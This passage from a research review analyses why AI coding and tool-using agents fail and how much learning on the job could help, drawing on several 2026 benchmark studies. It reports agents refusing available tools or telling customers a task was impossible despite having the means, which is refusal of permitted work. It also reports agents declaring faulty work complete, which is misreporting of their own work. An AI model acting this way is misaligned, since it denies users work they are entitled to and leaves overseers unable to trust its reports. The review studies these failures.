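| Topic files to consult when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the study was large enough to reliably detect only a very large effect. Khatri's simulations suggest that the study would have detected a true difference of 30 percentage points only 57% of the time. Detecting a 10-point difference 80% of the time would take about 120 to 200 tasks. Khatri also estimates that the effect is below 10 points for Claude Code and below 15 for Codex, but says the study lacked the power to establish equivalence.

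To explain the result, Khatri read the failures that came closest to passing and concluded that the agents lacked implementation skill, not knowledge of the project. One agent, working on Google's Firebase software, had to make the program renew its login token proactively. It wrote code that retried after a failure instead, and passed 109 tests but failed one. Khatri classes this as a poor design choice. Depending on how much the task description specified, a maintainer might instead say the agent didn't know what the project required.

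Khatri then reran the two near misses that were closest to a question of convention, 36 times in all. The guide never turned a failing task into a passing one. On the Firebase task, Claude Code passed two of three runs without a guide, one of three with the full guide and none of three with the topic files. Three runs per condition are too few to show that the guide did harm.

The guide did change how Claude Code worked on one project. It included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Without the warning, the agent ran the full set an average of 3.67 times per attempt. That fell to 2.44 times with the full guide and 1.67 with the topic files, and the average attempt became about 24% shorter. Khatri noticed this in five tasks, only after the planned analysis, so it needs confirming. The warning is the sort of fact a long-serving employee would know, but a count of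 failures would not measure the time it saved.

Khatri reports that a larger study, *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026), also found that guides had no significant effect on whether agents completed their tasks, while the cost rose by more than 20%. Another 2026 study, by Lulla and colleagues, which Khatri discusses, found that agents with a guide finished sooner and wrote less text. However, Khatri's guides were general documents of 248 to 1,236 words, and many tasks may not have depended on anything in them. Khatri leaves open whether agents would do better if given a fact that a task requires and that they can't work out for themselves. An experiment that supplied such a fact would be the most direct test of missing context in the narrow sense.

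### Lessons from earlier runs

Lessons drawn from an agent's own runs are closer to learning on the job than a guide, which contains what its writer thought an agent should know. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested skills, short written procedures that an agent can consult. For each task, a language model condensed several earlier runs, some successful and some not, into one skill. Agents then attempted the same task with that skill. The model had instructions to leave out file paths and task-specific data, but the conditions were still favourable because the agent was repeating a task that it or a similar agent had already tried.

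An LLM judge compared 528 sets of runs with and without earlier experience:

| Failure | No earlier experience | With a skill |
|---|---|---|
| Environment or setup | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| Wrong output format | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| Background service not kept running | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| Wrong algorithm or logic | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| Inadequate checking by running the code | 12.5% | 11.7% |
| Ran out of time | 1.7% | 4.4% |
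| Misapplied or ignored guidance | 0.8% | 10.0% |

Setup failures fell from about 28 runs to one. Once an agent has found setup steps that work, a later agent can repeat them. Failures caused by a wrong algorithm barely changed, and these are harder to prevent with a written procedure.

Success rose by only 2.8 percentage points with the skills, from 59.1% to 61.9%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 8.0. The skills prevented many failures, but new ones occurred when agents followed a skill mechanically or missed a condition in it. Counting the failures that a skill could have prevented would therefore have greatly overstated the benefit.

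It mattered more whether the lessons came from successful or failed runs. Across six combinations of agent and benchmark, skills made only from successful runs raised success by 11 to 29 points, while skills made only from failed runs lowered it by 2 to 11 points. Patel's saxophone students, who receive notes on what the last beginner got wrong, are in much the same position as the agents given skills from failed runs. But the gains from successful runs count against his wider claim that notes can't replace experience, at least when the next task is the same as the last.

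The judge credited procedure in 65.7% of the cases with a skill, and knowledge the agent had lacked in only 4.5%. Jiang, Huang and colleagues conclude that skills usually steady an agent's actions and seldom supply missing facts. But the two categories overlap, because their examples of procedural guidance include a workaround for a missing software package and a convention about file paths, both of which are facts an agent might lack. The 4.5% is therefore a poor measure of how often missing context mattered.

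The judge's labels are also open to doubt, because it attributed the agent's success to a skill in 10.4% of the runs with no earlier experience. At an earlier stage, the researchers used a model to label individual runs as showing missing knowledge, misused knowledge, a limit of capability or a problem with the environment. Those labels are more relevant to missing context, but the researchers give no counts for them.

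A smaller comparison on 26 command-line tasks tested whether just any extra text would help. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 50.0% of runs without help and 47.7% with a short plan based on the task's instructions. Success rose to 62.3% with cleaned-up records of earlier runs and 79.2% with skills made from those records. The skills were shorter than the records but helped more, so an agent can evidently have the right information in its input and still fail because of how it is written.

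Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Sentry* that lessons about past failures lowered performance when they stayed in the agent's input, because the agent applied them even when the failure wasn't occurring. Their system stores the lessons elsewhere and retrieves them only when it detects a matching failure. It adds a new lesson only after confirming that the agent recovered. The lessons also helped on tasks other than the ones they came from, which is a harder test than repeating the same task.

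Skills written by people have had equally mixed results. Jiang, Qi and colleagues cite one benchmark where curated skills raised the pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% and another where 92 of 98 skills had no statistically significant effect.

### When the workplace has changed

Lessons can also go out of date. In *The World Won't Stay Still*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) built simulated online shops and changed them in three stages. They first added a feature, then added shortcuts to existing information, and finally removed some tools. Before each task, some agents received records of work on earlier versions of the shop, and others received written summaries of that work. The researchers measured the share of a customer's successive requests that each agent satisfied.

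Averaged over the three changed versions, earlier experience rarely helped:

| Model | No earlier experience | Records | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.4% | 62.0% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.5% | 47.9% | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 49.0% | 49.2% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 48.6% | 46.6% | 46.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.3% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

Li, Xie and colleagues also sorted a sample of Claude Opus 4.5's failures by cause. In about 55% to 65% of them, the agent knew a suitable tool existed but didn't use it. Giving the agent records of earlier work barely changed this mix of failures. Summaries led to more failures in which the agent told the customer it couldn't do something, even though it had a tool to do it. They think the summaries had given the agent outdated beliefs about its tools.

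Their results don't fit that explanation well, though it is plausible. The increase was most noticeable in the original shop and after the first change. The researchers say agents received experience only from earlier versions of the shop, and the original had no earlier version. Yet success in the original shop differed between conditions by as much as 18 percentage points. Either the agents received some other experience there, or differences of that size can arise by chance, in which case most of the differences in the table could too.

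## How much of each taxonomy would an agent learn on the job?

None of these taxonomies measures how many failures an agent would avoid if it remembered its earlier work at the same workplace. Any estimate is an inference from categories designed for other purposes. It can start from the published shares, but it depends just as much on two fractions that nobody has measured.

### From a category's share to a learnable share

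Suppose a taxonomy attributes 20% of failures to missing knowledge. Learning on the job would prevent all of them only if every missing fact had come up before at the same workplace, and if remembering it was always enough. An estimate has to allow for both conditions in every category:

learnable share = sum over categories of (share of failures × fraction that recur × fraction of those that experience would prevent)

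If half of that 20% recur, and experience would prevent half of the recurring cases, the category contributes 5%.

A failure recurs, in this sense, only if the agent has needed the same information before. Suppose a company's agent fails 100 times because of 40 different missing facts. Unless someone explains the facts in advance, the agent has to fail once for each, so at most 60 failures are repeats.

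The last fraction depends partly on whether the agent finds out that it failed. In the command-line study, Zhao and colleagues found no visible sign of error in 28% of failed runs. Some causes are also easier to notice than others. A second model, given only the task's name and the beginning of each run, recognised 38% of the failed runs that had environment problems but only 15% of those with false premises. An agent may therefore learn more readily from a blocked download than from a wrong assumption.

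At a real workplace, people can tell the agent what it got wrong. In the developer logs that Tang and colleagues studied, 91% of the visible resolutions came after the developer pushed back, while agents corrected themselves in 3%. The 3% figure is probably too low for agents in general, because the study counted an episode only if a developer had complained.

Complaints in those logs also tended to recur from one session to the next. That is the best evidence on recurrence, but it doesn't give a value for the fraction.

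### Bounds for the command-line failures

Zhao and colleagues gave each failed run one cause, so their shares can be added without counting any run twice. The total depends on what counts as learnable:

| What counts as learnable | Upper limit | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Only facts specific to one workplace | Close to 0% | Nothing about one task's computer carries over to the next |
| Knowledge gaps | 24.0% | Every gap comes up again, and the agent remembers how it filled it |
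| Knowledge gaps, false premises and environment blockers | 63.5% | Every wrong assumption and every obstacle also concerns something lasting |

The lowest figure follows from how Terminal-Bench works. Each task starts in a fresh container, an isolated computing environment, so learning one container's folder layout would be of little use to an agent in the next. At a company, an agent would work with the same repositories and machines from day to day, so it could reuse what it learned about them.

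The 24.0% figure is an upper limit on what an agent could learn from experience, but a lot of that isn't specific to any workplace, and developers could teach it to every copy of the agent at once.

Most of the rise to 63.5% comes from false premises. The agent that misread the message about the missing "sudo" program could probably learn to avoid that mistake. On a permanent work machine, it could find out on the first day that "sudo" isn't installed and that it can create folders without it. The agent in the git run probably couldn't learn to avoid its mistake in the same way, because the current folder changes from task to task.

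The study's definition is also a reason to doubt the higher limit, because it assumes that the information needed to avoid a false premise was already available. An agent that ignored a fact in its input might also ignore a remembered copy. Memory would help more where the agent could have looked the fact up but didn't.

The upper limits of 24.0% and 63.5% assume that every case recurs and that experience would prevent every recurring case. If half of the cases recur and experience would prevent half of those, the 63.5% falls to 15.9%. If both fractions are 80%, it falls to 40.6%. Measuring these two fractions would narrow the estimate more than another round of labelling would.

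### The four taxonomies side by side

The table below sorts the categories of the other large taxonomies in the same way. Learning would "plausibly fix" a category defined by the agent's lack of knowledge or information. It "might fix" a category that covers guesses, skipped checks, outside obstacles or misjudgements of what somebody wanted, since these can come from not knowing the workplace. It "would not fix" a category in which the agent mostly had what it needed or no remembered fact would help. The sorting is a judgement, and none of these researchers proposed it.

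| Taxonomy | Would plausibly fix | Might fix | Would not fix | Low total | High total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues (MAST), share of labels | Failure to ask for clarification 6.8% | Unaware of when to stop 12.4%, too little checking 8.2%, stopping early 6.2%, lost history 2.8%, withheld information 0.85% | Repeated steps 15.7%, reasoning-action mismatch 13.2%, disobeyed task 11.8%, wrong verification 9.1%, derailment 7.4%, other modes 5.6% | 7% | 37% |
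| Barke and colleagues, share of runs | Under-specified intent 12.4% | Invented information 10.0%, misunderstood goal 7.6%, safety or access block 5.9%, system failure 4.7%, invalid tool call 0.6% | Misread output 30.6%, instructions or plan not followed 24.1%, no tool for the request 3.5% | 12% | 41% |
| Tang and colleagues, share of episodes | Underspecified instruction 15.4% | Undetermined 26.9%, premature action 11.1%, context loss 4.3%, default-driven override 2.4% | Instruction-following failure 36.5%, scope overreach 9.5% | 15% | 54% to 60% |
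| Zhao and colleagues, share of runs | Knowledge gap 24.0% | False premise 30.7%, environment blocker 8.8%, premature action 3.7% | Specification neglect 14.9%, capability limitation 8.8%, misread output 4.4%, ignored signal 4.1%, other 0.6% | 24% | 67% |

Even the low totals are upper limits, because they too set both fractions to 1. For instance, some of the help-desk failures under "under-specified intent" involve what one customer wanted on one occasion, which an agent could not learn from other customers. The high total for the command-line runs is above 63.5% because it also includes the 3.7% for premature action, on the assumption that an agent can learn to check before it acts.

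Lost history and context loss concern the current task, not earlier ones, so their placement assumes that a memory that lasts between tasks would also last through one. Missing knowledge can cause a default-driven override, even though it looks like plain disobedience. In Tang and colleagues' examples, one agent refused to call an available AI model because its own knowledge was out of date, and another declined to take a screenshot although it had a tool for that. An agent that remembered using the screenshot tool before would be less likely to make the second mistake.

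The low totals differ mainly because the taxonomies describe different things. MAST describes how agents behave in a team and has no category for lacking knowledge, so a missing fact appears only if an agent should have asked about it. It also has no category for outside obstacles. When Barke and colleagues ran their automatic tool on 1,022 runs from the MAST data, 7.6% received a label with no counterpart in MAST, such as a system failure or a safety block. MAST's high total would probably be higher if it had categories for these.

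The high totals are large mostly because the middle categories are vague. In the developer logs, the largest middle category is "undetermined", which is not evidence for or against learning on the job. Without it, the high total falls to between 27% and 33%.

### How overlapping labels limit the total

Tang and colleagues' total is a range because an episode could have two causes. Their cause shares add up to 106%, so about 6% of episodes had two. The shares in the first two columns add up to 60%, but that counts an episode twice if both its causes are in those columns. If that were true of every episode with two causes, the real share would be 54%.

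The uncertainty is much greater for MAST, where runs can have many labels. If every run had exactly three, the 37% of labels that learning might fix would average 1.1 per run. Those labels could be spread across every run, or they could make up all the labels in 37% of runs and be absent from the rest.

Learning on the job would remove every labelled problem from 37% of runs in the bunched case, but possibly from none in the even case, where each run would still have other problems. The published shares are compatible with both cases, so converting MAST's total into a share of runs requires the labels for each run.

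### Can experience teach an agent to check?

False premises make the largest difference to any of these totals, and many of them occur because the agent didn't check. Most of that share belongs in the estimate if agents learn to check from experience, but very little does if failing to check is a fixed weakness of the model.

There is good evidence that the weakness varies with the prompt and the scaffold. Telling GPT-5-mini to explore before acting raised its success rate on the harder tasks in the simulated apps by 18 percentage points. Changing the scaffold changed the share of Claude Sonnet 4's command-line failures that were epistemic by more than 20 points.

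*TRACE* (2026), a training method, comes closer to learning from experience. It compares an agent's successful and failed runs in one environment, identifies abilities the agent lacks, and generates practice environments for each. Training in these environments changes a small add-on set of weights for each ability. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the method raised the score on τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, by 15.3 points. Its score was 8.6 points higher than the score from improving the agent's prompt, and on SWE-bench Verified it was 10 points higher.

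This suggests that an agent's own failures contain enough information to teach it better habits, and that training can instil those habits more effectively than written advice, at least in a fairly small model. It fits Patel's doubts about notes better than Lambert's preference for supplying context. However, an agent with a job doesn't normally get practice environments built around its weaknesses, so the method is more like sending an employee on a course than letting them learn from ordinary work.

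The case for a fixed weakness is that the same failures occur in many systems. Epistemic errors accounted for at least 44% of failures in each of the 21 command-line systems. *TRACE* by Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues, which is unrelated to the other work of that name and was presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examined about 10,000 runs on four benchmarks. The runs came from GPT-5.4 Mini, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2.5, Llama 3.3 70B and three small Qwen3 models.

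The researchers divide failures into faulty plans and actions, poor monitoring of progress, and poor evaluation of the outcome. Some patterns recurred across benchmarks and model families, and the researchers attribute these to weak abilities such as self-correction and keeping track of the current state. If an agent makes the same kind of mistake in a shop, a household simulation and a function-calling test, the cause probably isn't unfamiliarity with any one of them.

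Both sides can be right, because a weakness that many models share may still respond to training. Learning on the job matters when that training has to happen at a particular workplace. A developer who trained a general habit of checking into the model once would improve the agent everywhere, but knowing what to check depends more on the workplace. An employee who knows that a shared server deletes old files every Friday will look for them on Monday before starting work, whereas a careful newcomer might check ten other things first.

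False premises about lasting features of a workplace therefore belong most clearly in the estimate. No published label separates them from assumptions about the task at hand, so dividing the 30.7% would require rereading the runs.

### What stronger models fix without a memory

Better models may eliminate some of these failures before agents can learn on the job. In the customer-service experiment with six assistants, GPT-5.6-Sol failed to obtain facts far less often than GPT-5.2, although neither had a memory of earlier trials. This is the clearest sign that models can get better at looking for information without workplace experience.

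Larger studies of strong models are less informative because their labels mostly describe what went wrong, not why. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. They then used Gemini 3.1 Pro to label almost 6,000 failures on the hardest tasks, with up to three labels per run. These failures came from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro itself, each run in two scaffolds. On a sample of nearly 200 runs that people also labelled, Gemini's labels agreed with theirs at a kappa of 0.51.

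| Label | Share of failed runs, lowest to highest of six model-scaffold pairs |
|---|---|
| Wrong factual answer | 23.2% to 27.3% |
| Bug in the program's logic | 15.3% to 22.5% |
| Passed the tests the agent could run, failed the hidden ones | 4.9% to 10.0% |
| Blocked by the environment | 2.9% to 9.3% |
| Delivered nothing | 1.4% to 7.3% |
| Syntax error | 0.6% to 1.4% |
| Six less reliable labels combined | 16.7% to 24.3% |

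The first label covers wrong answers whether the agent misread a source, never searched for one or didn't know the subject. At least 14% of the failures in each pair received no label.

Shi and colleagues tried two labels that are closer to missing context, one for doing too little web research and one for requirements that the test enforced but the instructions never stated. They left both out of the main results because their human annotators didn't agree on them well enough. One group of annotators never used the web-research label.

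Of the remaining labels, "Blocked by the environment" is the closest to unavailable information. It covers missing data, credentials and tools when the agent had no reasonable workaround. For GPT-5.4, it applied to 3.5% of failures in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, and 9.3% in Terminus-2. With experience, an agent could learn whom to ask for a password, but it would still lack an image-reading tool that nobody had installed.

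Faulty tasks also account for a larger share of failures as models improve. When human reviewers examined the hardest candidate tasks, they rejected about a third as broken. One set of tasks asked about a speaker's emotion or identity, but the conversion to the new format had removed the audio. A stronger or more experienced model couldn't solve such a task. The labelled failures probably include many broken tasks, because Shi and colleagues chose tasks with low success rates.

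Gao, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *EngiWorld*, tested more recent models on professional engineering software, including programs for designing mechanical parts and circuit boards. Seven models attempted 306 tasks. The researchers classified each run with a score of zero by how it ended:

| Model | Score out of 100 | Failures analysed | Ended with the agent declaring the work complete | Ended at the turn limit |
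|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.7 | 167 | 124 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.6 | 186 | 162 | 24 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 26.3 | 224 | 87 | 131 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 26.1 | 224 | 90 | 133 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.9 | 221 | 55 | 137 |
| Kimi K3 | 24.3 | 230 | 126 | 94 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 16.7 | 254 | 68 | 155 |

About three quarters of Claude Opus 5's failures, and 87% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, ended with the agent declaring faulty work complete. Gao and colleagues attribute this to weak checking of the agent's own work. Greater ability hasn't made the stronger models reliable at checking, but they don't necessarily check less carefully than the weaker ones. The weaker models ran out of turns more often, so they had fewer chances to make a false declaration.

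Learning on the job might help most with tasks that pass through several programs, where only 6 of 168 runs succeeded. Four of these tasks also had a version that let the agent choose its own software and order of work. The agent succeeded in 13 of 28 runs on that version, but in none of the 28 runs where both were prescribed. The version with free choice also required fewer intermediate files, so the agent had fewer ways to fail.

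Employers often prescribe the software and the order of work, and experienced staff know where files tend to go wrong when they move between programs. An agent could learn this too, though one run gives some reason for caution. The agent noticed that a drawing had lost its scale on import and corrected the units. After a crash, it imported the drawing again, the error came back, and it never finished the task.

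Neither study shows whether stronger models reduce failures caused by unavailable information. There is little reason to expect them to, since even a very capable agent can't read a decision that nobody wrote down. If models improve at everything else, these failures will make up a larger share of the total without becoming more frequent. For example, if 5 of 100 failures come from unavailable information and better models eliminate half of the other 95, the share rises from 5% to about 10%.

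### Why a run can fail without its labelled cause

The formula estimates how many labelled causes learning would remove. The number of extra successes is smaller, because a run can contain another problem that would still make it fail.

Suppose a task has three stages, and an agent has a 30% chance of making a fatal mistake at each. It succeeds in 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34% of runs and fails in 66%. Annotators who label the first fatal mistake will attribute 30 of those 66 percentage points, or 46% of failures, to the first stage. If the agent learns from experience to avoid every mistake at that stage, it succeeds in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of runs. The failure rate drops from 66% to 51%, a reduction of only 22%, because about half of the runs that failed at the first stage would have failed later.

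Gao and colleagues found a similar result in 60 tasks that required an agent to build a model from an engineering drawing using the mouse and keyboard. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 9 tasks when it had to find and open the drawing itself, and 19 when the researchers put the drawing directly in its instructions. Of the 51 tasks it had failed, it now solved 15 and still failed 36. It also failed 5 of the 9 tasks it had solved before, which reduced the net gain to 10. Those losses may be chance, since agents vary from run to run.

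The command-line bounds also shrink when converted to success rates. The agents passed 34% of their runs. If learning removed every knowledge gap, the success rate would rise to 50% if all the runs that had failed because of those gaps then passed, and to 42% if half did. For the 63.5% limit, the corresponding rates are 76% and 55%, and both still assume that every cause recurs and that experience always prevents it.

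Most of the successful command-line runs succeeded despite an error, so better recovery could fix some of the same failed runs as better knowledge. The shares of failures that different remedies could fix may therefore add up to more than 100%. Even if the learnable share is high, better checking or recovery might prevent most of the same failures.
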